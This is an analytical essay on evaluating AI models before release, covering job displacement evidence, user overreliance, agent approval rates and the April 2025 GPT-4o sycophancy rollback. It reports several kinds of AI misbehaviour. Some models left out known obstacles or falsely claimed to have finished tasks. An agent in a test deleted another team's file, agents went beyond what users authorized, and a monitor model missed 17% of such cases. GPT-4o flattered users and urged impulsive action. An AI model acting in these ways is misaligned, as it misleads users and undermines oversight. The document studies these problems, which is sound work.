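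These tests leave out some parts of a job. In GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, the model gets one set of instructions and hands in one result. A real client may change the brief halfway through, and an employee is supposed to know company policy and notice when a request conflicts with it. These duties could keep a person employed even if a model does most of the measurable work, or they could take up so little of the week that an employer might combine them into fewer jobs. Only usage data and labor statistics collected after release can show which happens.

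### Where developers report the scores

Developers publish many of these results as evidence of quality. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 lists scores on professional tasks under capabilities, not risks, and its card for Claude Opus 5 does the same with "real-world professional work." When Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2, it put the 41.3% under "Knowledge work" in a table comparing the model with its competitors.

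OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, promises "a step change in professional work" and reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also gives scores of 50.0% on internal design tasks and 40.9% on internal data science tasks. The tables contain no result for GDPval, although OpenAI created that benchmark partly to track progress over time. When a developer changes which tests it reports, readers can't easily tell how much closer its models have come to doing a given job.

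OpenAI has to add safeguards when a model scores high in biology, but not when it scores high in design. A good reason for the difference is that a model that can do a $633 design project also helps small businesses that could never have afforded one. Making the model worse at design would remove the threat to designers, but it would also take away that benefit.

However, a displacement threshold wouldn't have to block a release. A developer could promise that once a model matched professionals on half of the tasks in an occupation, it would publish the model's cost and error rate for that occupation and notify labor authorities before the launch. The authorities would still have to work out how many jobs were at risk, but they could start before employers had the model.

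## Whether jobs and pay change after release

Employers' use of a model becomes visible only after release, in usage records, company payrolls and government surveys. As of late 2026, these sources suggest that young people are finding it harder to get certain office jobs. They don't establish how much of this is due to AI and can't connect it to any single model.

### The Anthropic Economic Index

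The Anthropic Economic Index is a regular study of how people use Claude. Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day for the latest report, from June, whereas earlier reports each used conversations from a single week.

Claude does much of the labeling itself. Anthropic explained in January that Claude answers the same questions about every conversation in the sample, such as whether it was for work, study or personal use, and how much Claude decided on its own. Anthropic also matches each conversation to a task, and the task to the occupation it typically belongs to. If a nurse asks Claude to tighten a report for her manager, the index may count this as an editor's work. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't conclusively identify users' jobs.

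A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task with little or no further input. This includes plain instructions ("translate this document") and feedback loops, in which the user sends the result back for changes, such as making an email more casual. Conversations in which the user and Claude work through the task together count as augmentation.

The share of automated conversations depends partly on the product. The median blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Claude's chat and Cowork products, but one human prompt in Claude Code. The share could therefore rise because customers switch products, even if no employer changes its staff.

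A request to translate a document looks the same in the records whether it replaces a paid translator, saves a bilingual employee an hour, or lets a small shop read a letter it would never have paid to translate. The index also leaves out work people do with other companies' models.

Anthropic linked usage records to a survey of about 9,700 users. One in ten thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their own job within a year, slightly below the normal US rate of job loss. Respondents worried more about others, and over a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose their job above 60%. People who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about their pay and prospects. But about 30% of respondents had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and Anthropic excluded people who rarely used Claude. The survey also probably missed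 people who lost their Claude account when they lost their job.

### Payroll records of young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence of an effect on jobs. It compares occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, using records of millions of workers through June 2026 from ADP, the largest US payroll company. It found no evidence of widespread job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

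The 19% figure is the gap in young workers' employment between more and less exposed occupations, not the share who lost their jobs to AI. If employment in both groups started at 100 and rose to 110 in the less exposed occupations, a 19% gap would put it at about 89 in the more exposed ones. The gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI as a substitute for human work.

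The researchers tested several other explanations. Higher interest rates could have reduced hiring in industries that depend on borrowing, and technology companies could have been correcting earlier overhiring. The gap remained when the researchers accounted for exposure to interest rates, and when they excluded technology companies and computer occupations.

Other checks weakened the result. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Company-wide hiring cuts can also hurt young programmers for reasons unrelated to AI, such as when a software company halves all its hiring because sales are poor. In an earlier version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) still found a 16% relative decline after allowing for shocks to whole companies. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸,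 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that with the revised data, the results depend more on the choice of statistical model after this kind of adjustment. The researchers call their findings early, descriptive indicators, not causal estimates.

They also found that employers had adjusted the number of jobs rather than base pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, by Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo, found the reverse. It used Anthropic's usage data to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. In the occupations with the most AI use, real wage growth declined by 6.7% after 2023, and employment did not detectably change. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while top earners saw no significant effect.

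The employment results can both be right, because a shortfall among 22- to 25-year-olds may be too small to show up in an occupation's total employment. The wage result is harder to explain. Hiring fewer juniors should tend to raise an occupation's average pay, since juniors usually earn the least. Low-paid US workers got unusually large raises after the pandemic, so slower pay growth after 2023 could partly be a return to normal.

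### Graduates in the summer of 2026

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect in data from the US government's monthly household survey. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They focused on June to August, when this group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

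The rate in summer 2026 did not jump compared with previous summers or rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without a degree. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but had not recently looked for one. This added almost two points to the rate but did not change the conclusion.

The choice of comparison year matters because the pandemic disrupted the labor market. Employers were competing for staff in 2022, so almost any later year looks worse by comparison. Fairlie and Wu used the previous four years as their baseline instead of a single year.

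This study and the payroll study measure different things. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café counts as employed in the government survey, but is missing from the payroll study's count of young programmers. The survey also covers far fewer young graduates than ADP's records do, so it could miss a modest rise in unemployment.

Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes a Strada Institute survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46% said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% said they had reduced it. These are shares of employers, so they don't show whether the total number of entry-level hires rose. If 46 small companies each hired two more people and 13 large ones each hired 20 fewer, the total would fall by 168.

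### 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. The report compares US white-collar employment in 2026 with the level it would have reached if its 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that there are about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the roughly 33.4 million projected from the trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

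The size of the shortfall depends on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment would have grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 anyway, there would be no gap. The report also lists higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible contributors. Overhiring is a good explanation for the fall since 2023 but a less complete one for the shortfall, because companies that hired too many people in 2021 and then corrected should have returned to the old trend, rather than ending up 1.5 million jobs below it.

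Job advertisements provide some evidence that AI affects entry-level jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. That share barely changed in the economy as a whole.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI since May 2023. That averages about 5,000 a month, compared with more than a million layoffs and dismissals nationwide in a typical month. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) puts the number attributed to AI in October 2026 at only about 1,200. Goldman also estimates that data centers have created 319,000 construction jobs, though a laid-off marketing writer is unlikely to get one of them.

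The count of job cuts attributed to AI depends on what companies choose to announce. A company with falling sales may blame AI because this makes a cut look like progress, while another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. The count also leaves out people who were never hired.

*AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,250 US workers in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Among the roughly 160 million people in work, that would be almost 5 million, more than 20 times Goldman's count. But the estimate rests on fewer than 40 respondents, who may not know why their employer let them go. About 9% of all those surveyed said AI had helped them get a promotion or other advancement.

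Interviews with employers show how a company can need fewer people without laying anyone off. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Neely (2026) points out in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that two-thirds of these companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One company planned to hire over 90% fewer document reviewers after it began using an agent to check documents.

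Nine of the companies had also cut outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal work, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026). The people who lose that work are employed by other firms, possibly in another country, so the companies can truthfully report no layoffs. These companies all buy Claude, which makes them a poor sample of the economy. Still, one might expect Anthropic to prefer a finding that its customers were hiring more.

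Anthropic's own hiring has changed in a similar way. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring as the company used more agents. By August 2026, agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

### Why the data can't isolate one model

Suppose an insurance company hires six claims handlers in spring 2027, down from ten the year before. A researcher wants to know whether Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, caused the drop.

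The company may have fewer claims to process, or it may have hired too many people earlier. Comparing claims handlers with workers in less exposed jobs rules out some of these explanations, but at best it shows the effect of AI in general.

Several models could have done the work. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic released three versions of Fable, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* describes research on OpenRouter, a platform where users can easily switch between models. The research found that leading models stayed on top for only a few months, but older ones often kept their users. The insurer might therefore still be using a model from the previous spring.

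Putting a model to work also takes time. The insurer has to connect the model to claims records, adapt it and test it, and the insurer pays these fixed costs before it saves anything. If this work takes nine months, the hiring cut in spring 2027 resulted from a decision made in summer 2026, before Fable 5.2 existed. Or the insurer may have stopped hiring because it expects better models in 2028.

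Layoffs may come much later than the drop in hiring. Companies often start by leaving jobs unfilled, because that requires no announcement or severance pay. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman's Joseph Briggs found companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If the insurer waits for a recession in 2029 to dismiss 50 people, the recession will look like the cause, and any model from 2026 will be long out of date.

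### Staggered access

Researchers can isolate the effect of a single release on financial markets because prices react quickly. MIT FutureTech describes a study in which yields on long-term bonds consistently fell after major AI releases. This suggests that investors came to expect a smaller or later economic transformation. But the method measures investors' beliefs rather than jobs or pay, and employers react far more slowly than bond traders.

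A developer could create a better comparison by giving companies access at different times, in random order. The effect on hiring would then be:

effect = (change at companies with early access) − (change at companies still waiting)

If companies that get the model early go from ten junior hires to eight, and companies still waiting for it go from ten to nine, the model has reduced hiring by one person per company. Interest rates and rival models affect both groups, so their effects largely cancel out.

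The experiment would have to be large, because a new model is often only somewhat better than the last one. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n ≈ 16 × (s/d)²

companies, where s is the standard deviation of hiring changes across companies and d is the size of the effect. If hiring changes have a standard deviation of 30% and the model reduces hiring by 2%, each group needs about 3,600 companies. Few developers would keep that many customers waiting for the year or more that the effect might take to appear, and those customers could buy a rival's model in the meantime.

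Competition between companies with early access and those still waiting would also distort the result. If the first group wins business from the second, it may hire more people while the second hires fewer. The model would then appear to create jobs, even if total employment had fallen. Staggering access by region would reduce this problem for restaurants and local law firms, though not for software companies that sell everywhere.

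A cheaper option is to link usage records to payrolls, with privacy protections. Researchers could then see whether the companies that automated the most claims work also hired the fewest claims handlers. Without random assignment, they would still have to check whether those companies had planned to shrink anyway.

### Should expected job losses delay a release?

The argument for delaying release is that job losses could come quickly and do lasting damage. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in just over a year, and laws and training programs rarely change that fast. Goldman projects that AI could displace one in 11 workers. If employers wait for a recession to cut those jobs, many of those workers could be looking for work at the same time.

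Losing a job can also hurt someone long after they find another. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a new job, and that those aged 35 and older are affected most. Young people who never get a first job miss the training it would have given them. One company in Anthropic's interviews decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives now use AI to query databases themselves, and it may have trouble finding senior analysts in ten years.

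Opponents of delaying a model's release argue that nobody elected developers to decide whose jobs to protect at the expense of customers who would benefit from cheaper work. A delay by one developer would achieve little if employers could use a rival's model or one from last year.

They also argue that taxes, training and income support can help workers without giving up the benefits. Suppose a model would replace 100,000 people who earn $60,000 a year, at a third of the cost. A six-month delay would preserve $3 billion of pay but cost employers $2 billion in savings. A tax on those savings could instead pay the workers half their old wage for the six months, with $500 million left over. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy, would rather use such revenue to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services than rely on cash payments.

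Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the US economy in 2030. In the model, unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI doubles the normal rate of growth. Knowledge workers do badly only if growth is faster than any in economic history, and society would then be far richer and could afford to compensate them. But Anthropic would profit from releasing AI models, and a government that could afford to compensate workers might not do so.

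Current evidence doesn't justify delaying an ordinary release over its effect on jobs. The effects so far seem gradual and seem to come from many models, so holding one model back for a few months would protect few people. Delay would make more sense for a model that let employers replace most workers in an occupation at once, if a government had a specific program to prepare during the delay.

### What a usable trigger would need

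Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's safety framework makes release depend on whether a model would displace workers, and newer proposals also focus on other dangers. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models and graduated limits on autonomous AI research, but its summary doesn't list job losses among the grounds for restricting a model.

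A trigger based on employment data could apply only to later models, since the data arrive after a release. It would also have to cover every large developer, because nobody can tell whose model caused a decline. For example, a government might act if hiring of workers under 25 in an occupation fell 10% further over six months than in less exposed occupations.

If a labor agency tracked 100 occupations every quarter and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would get about five false alarms a quarter. Requiring the same signal from a second, independent source would reduce this to about one a year. Payroll records and government surveys share some errors, so the actual number would be higher if the agency used those two sources.

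The response should also reflect how uncertain this evidence is. After an alarm, developers could have to give the agency usage data for the occupation and early access to their next models, and the affected workers could get extra income support. Only much stronger evidence, such as a sharp fall in employment among experienced workers too, would justify delaying a release. An elected government should set the threshold for a delay in advance, because a developer has too much to gain from setting it high.

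## Whether users accept wrong answers

A model can do harm when people who use it at work believe its wrong answers. The GPT-4 system card calls this overreliance and describes three ways it can happen: people may stop looking for errors because they trust the model, supervise it too loosely for the task, or use it in a field they don't know well enough to spot a mistake. Over time, they may also lose skills or never learn them.

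OpenAI wrote that hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, "can become more dangerous as models become more truthful", because people come to trust a model that is usually right. GPT-4's errors were already more convincing than those of earlier models, partly because it stated them in an authoritative tone and alongside accurate details. OpenAI published no figures with this claim, and whether it is true depends on how one counts.

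### Two ways to count

Every answer is right or wrong, and the user either accepts or rejects it.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Good outcome | Underreliance |
| Answer is wrong | Overreliance | Good outcome |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong answers that users accept. The underreliance rate is the share of right answers that they reject.

| | Older model | Better model |
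|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 14 | 4 |
| Overreliance rate | 70% | 80% |
| Right answers rejected | 18 of 180 | 8 of 195 |
| Underreliance rate | 10% | 4% |
| Accepted errors per 100 answers | 7 | 2 |

The overreliance rate, the share of wrong answers that users accept, rises even though users end up with far fewer errors. A rule capping this rate at 75% would block the better model and pass the older one. A limit of five accepted errors per 100 answers would do the opposite, so a release criterion has to specify which measure it uses.

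Accepted errors per answer is usually the better measure because it is more closely related to harm. But the total number of accepted errors also depends on how much people use the model. If they ask the better model four times as many questions, they will accept 16 errors instead of 14. The errors also need to be weighted by severity, since one wrong drug dose matters more than ten wrong film dates.

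The overreliance rate is still useful when a developer argues that a model is safe because a person checks its work. If the rate is 80%, the person catches one error in five.

A rising rate doesn't prove that people have become careless, because checking finds fewer errors as a model improves. At two minutes per answer, checking all 200 answers takes 400 minutes, which is 20 minutes for each of the older model's 20 errors and 80 minutes for each of the better model's 5. Checking less is reasonable for film dates but not for drug doses.

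### How often models guess

Developers can measure some of the risk without involving users, by testing how often a model is wrong and whether it indicates when an answer is uncertain. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. When a model is well calibrated, users can focus their checking on the answers it gives with low confidence.

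A model that guesses in the same tone it uses for facts takes that option away. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that standard training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so the model does best by always guessing. If a wrong answer costs k points, a guess with probability p of being right is worthwhile only if:

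p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k/(1 + k)

With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A nine-point penalty raises that threshold to 90%, which might suit medical questions better.

The testing company Artificial Analysis uses a penalty of one point in its benchmark of factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer costs nothing. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate":

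wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort. Of the questions Astra failed to get right, it gave a wrong answer to 59% and a partial answer or none to the rest. The rate's name is easy to misread as the share of all answers that were wrong, so "guessing rate" is a better description.

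In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The published accuracies and net scores allow a rough estimate of what a user would see after 1,000 questions.

| Model | Guessing rate | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
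| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 480 | 20 | 500 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 580 | 45 | 375 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 650 | 175 | 175 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | 790 | 120 | 90 |

Fable 5.2 guesses at least as readily as Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it has more factual knowledge. Argon gives the fewest wrong answers but leaves about half the questions without a full answer. A user who can easily look things up may prefer Argon, while someone who would otherwise guess may be better off with Fable.

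A model can also have a low guessing rate because it knows very little and declines to answer almost every question. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A release criterion based on the guessing rate alone would favor such a model over every leading one.

Models have become much better at these questions. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). A year later Fable 5.2 scored 67, even though the company had removed questions that had become too easy. Guessing rates have fallen less steadily. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. It rose to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra, although the benchmark had changed in between. The effort setting also matters,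 since Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high.

The scores probably don't come from memorized questions. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private, and across 86 models the average scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points. But the benchmark is deliberately hard, so its scores don't measure how often a model is wrong in ordinary conversation.

OpenAI publishes its own hallucination rate, which is much lower. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that on the day GPT-6 Astra launched, OpenAI's announcement first gave a rate of 4.2% and later 2%. OpenAI also lowered the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, because it had run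 the test with the wrong settings. A criterion that depended on a few percentage points would have been hard to apply on launch day.

### Whether people notice

None of these figures involves a user, but court records provide some evidence of what happens when people rely on false answers in serious work. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a public tracker listed 1,598 US court cases involving citations made up by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one case, a court sanctioned attorneys more than $110,000 for submitting 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations.

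Lawyers can look up a citation in minutes, so these failures have little to do with a lack of expertise. But we can't calculate an overreliance rate from the tracker, because nobody knows how many false citations lawyers caught before filing or how many the courts missed. The rise could come from more lawyers using AI rather than from lawyers checking less.

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide which answers are wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed training in the use of AI, into two groups. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group got sound advice in every case, while the other got advice with deliberate errors in three.

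The doctors who got some bad advice scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. It was probably larger on the three cases with bad advice, since the average includes three cases with good advice. The study was small and involved no real patients, but it shows that training doesn't reliably protect experts from bad advice.

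Shaw and Nave (2026) tested a much larger group, 1,372 people across three experiments, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Participants solved reasoning puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. Some could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers controlled whether its answers were right. In the first experiment, people with the assistant scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when its answers were right, and 15 points lower when they were wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback improved performance but did not remove the effect.

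Users can rely too much on an assistant and still be more accurate on average with it than without it. If these effects stayed the same however often the assistant was wrong, access to it would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time (15 / (15 + 25)). Current models are right far more often than that on many tasks. But some people can be harmed even when the average improves, and better treatment for others doesn't compensate a patient who gets the wrong treatment.

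Experimenters also have the assistant give wrong answers much more often than it would in ordinary use. People who see an assistant fail on half the cases have much more reason to be suspicious than someone who has seen 200 good answers in a row, so the experiments may underestimate how often people accept a rare error.

### Learning and loss of skill

People need some knowledge of a subject to notice when a model's answers about it are wrong. If using a model keeps them from gaining that knowledge, they will accept more wrong answers later, even if the model doesn't change.

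*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Some students practiced mathematics with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, some with a tutoring version that gave hints, and some with only their books and notes. The chat version raised practice scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the chat version scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI, while those who had used the tutoring version did about as well as that group.

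Both versions would have counted as successes in a product test that measured only practice scores, but even the tutor's large advantage disappeared once students had to work alone.

Adults learning on the job can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study done at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished slightly faster, but the small difference could have been due to chance.

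Developers who asked the assistant to explain things scored much better than those who had it write the code. But developers chose how to use it, so the difference may be partly or wholly because the more curious ones asked for explanations. The quiz came right after the tasks, and a few weeks of practice could have closed or widened the gap.

Evidence that people lose skills they already have is weaker. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths in the colon. In 1,443 examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centers introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomized, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

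All three studies used AI systems that were out of date by late 2026. A developer can't tell from these results whether a better model would explain things more clearly or leave people with even less reason to learn.

### Approving what an agent does

An agent's mistakes can take effect before anyone reads its answer, so many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding tool approved 93% of these requests. The figure doesn't show how many requests users read, because a careful user with a well-behaved agent would also approve nearly all of them.

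Serious violations are so rare that careful and careless users get almost the same results from day to day. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received one serious flag in about 1,600 tasks. If each task produced ten permission requests and one request in the flagged task was dangerous, about one request in 16,000 would be dangerous. Someone who answered 50 requests a day would see a dangerous one about every 320 working days. By then, clicking "approve" would be a habit, and a user who read every request would have spent many hours on harmless ones.

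Reading a request may not be enough either, because a user can see from a command what an agent will do but often not what will result. When an agent in Gray Swan's test deleted another team's file, for example, a user might not have been able to tell from the file's name alone that anyone needed it.

Users also depend on what the agent reports about its own work, and newer models' reports aren't always more reliable. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim that it had completed a task. But *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found both GPT-6.2 models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about. A user who relies on such a report can approve the next step without knowing about those obstacles.

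Many users stop approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have replaced approval with more effective supervision, watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong, though this can't prevent a harmful action that takes only a second.

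Another AI model can do part of the checking. Claude Code's auto mode uses one to block risky actions, so people get fewer approval requests and may read the remaining ones more carefully. In Anthropic's tests, the model missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. The fact that people approve 93% of requests doesn't show whether they would have caught more of these cases.

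A developer could test human approval directly by inserting harmless fake violations into an agent's requests and measuring the share that users reject. Airports test security staff similarly by adding images of weapons to X-rays of bags. If users approved 90% of the fake violations, the developer could hardly count their approval as a safeguard.

### Remedies and what they cost

To keep users from accepting GPT-4's wrong answers, OpenAI relied mainly on documentation and cautious wording in the model's responses. It also urged companies building on the model to tell users about its limits and not to suggest that it was human. But OpenAI warned that cautious wording could make users more likely to accept wrong answers. Some of its early studies suggested that users came to trust the model because it seemed careful, and they might stop noticing the cautions over time.

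Later experiments provide some evidence that cautious wording helps. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from an AI search tool. When the tool expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and got more answers right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. The benefit also depends on calibration, because a model that sounds equally doubtful about everything doesn't help users decide what to check.

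Sources can also help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested answers with and without explanations and sources on 308 people. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources. But sources take time to read, and the court cases show that a made-up citation can pass for a real one if nobody looks it up.

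A stronger remedy is to make people think before they see the answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several such designs with 199 participants, including one that made people decide for themselves first and one that made them wait for the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But people rated the most effective designs worst, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others.

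A forced pause of 30 seconds on each of 100 answers a day takes 50 minutes of a user's time. A company that adds such pauses may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, and its satisfaction scores may fall. Pauses therefore make most sense where an error would be serious and hard to reverse, such as in writing a prescription or deleting a database.

The tutoring version of GPT-4 avoided the harm to learning partly because teachers had supplied the solutions and common mistakes for the practice problems. Teachers can't do this for every question a general-purpose assistant receives, and an adult with a deadline may not want hints.

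### What a test before launch could look like

Recent system cards don't appear to include an experiment on whether people catch a model's errors. The model safety part of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) covers jailbreaks, health and hallucinations, and uses simulated users in some mental health tests. Its section on performance in cases that users flagged comes closest to evidence about people, but these cases leave out the errors users accepted, since users can flag only the errors they notice.

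Developers already recruit people for other tests, such as Anthropic's exercise with biologists. An experiment on reliance would be easier to run because it requires no dangerous subject matter. The developer could randomly assign people to the new model or its predecessor and give them realistic tasks with known answers. The experiment should use errors the models make, since invented ones may be easier to spot, and keep them about as rare as in normal use.

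Rare errors make the experiment larger. By the sample-size rule used earlier for the hiring experiment, detecting a rise in overreliance from 70% to 80% requires each group to see about

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d² = 16 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.10² = 300

wrong answers, where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. If 2.5% of answers are wrong, each group needs 12,000 answers. That could mean 300 people with 40 answers each, or 600 people in total. At three minutes per answer and $30 an hour, they would cost $36,000 to pay. Doctors or lawyers would cost several times as much, but this is still a small sum for a company that trains frontier models.

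A third group without AI would show whether people do better with the model than without it. The developer would also need to report how serious the accepted errors were and how results differed between experts and beginners. It should test the actual product, because where a source link or warning appears can change what people check. Users might also be less likely to question a model that flatters them, so in some tasks the user should start with a wrong belief.

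A developer could decide in advance that people using the new model must accept no more serious errors per task than people using the old one. If they accepted more, the developer could still release the model but change the interface, require confirmation for certain actions, or limit the model's use in medicine until a new test gave a better result.

Such an experiment could fit into a few weeks of testing before launch, but a study of skill loss could not, because doctors or programmers would have to use the model for months and then work without it. A developer could start that study at launch and use the results for a later model, as long as some participants agreed to keep practicing without AI.

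## Whether users are flattered or become emotionally dependent

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. It can harm a user even when all the model's facts are correct. For example, if a man asks whether to leave a steady job to sell his paintings, a sycophantic model might praise the paintings, call the plan brave and give correct advice on setting up a website.

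Emotional dependence is harder to spot in any one reply. A model could answer a lonely person kindly and sensibly every evening for a year while that person gradually stops calling friends. A tester who read the conversations one at a time might approve them all.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI released the update over April 24 and 25, and by April 27 it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

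In training, OpenAI has a model write replies to prompts, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

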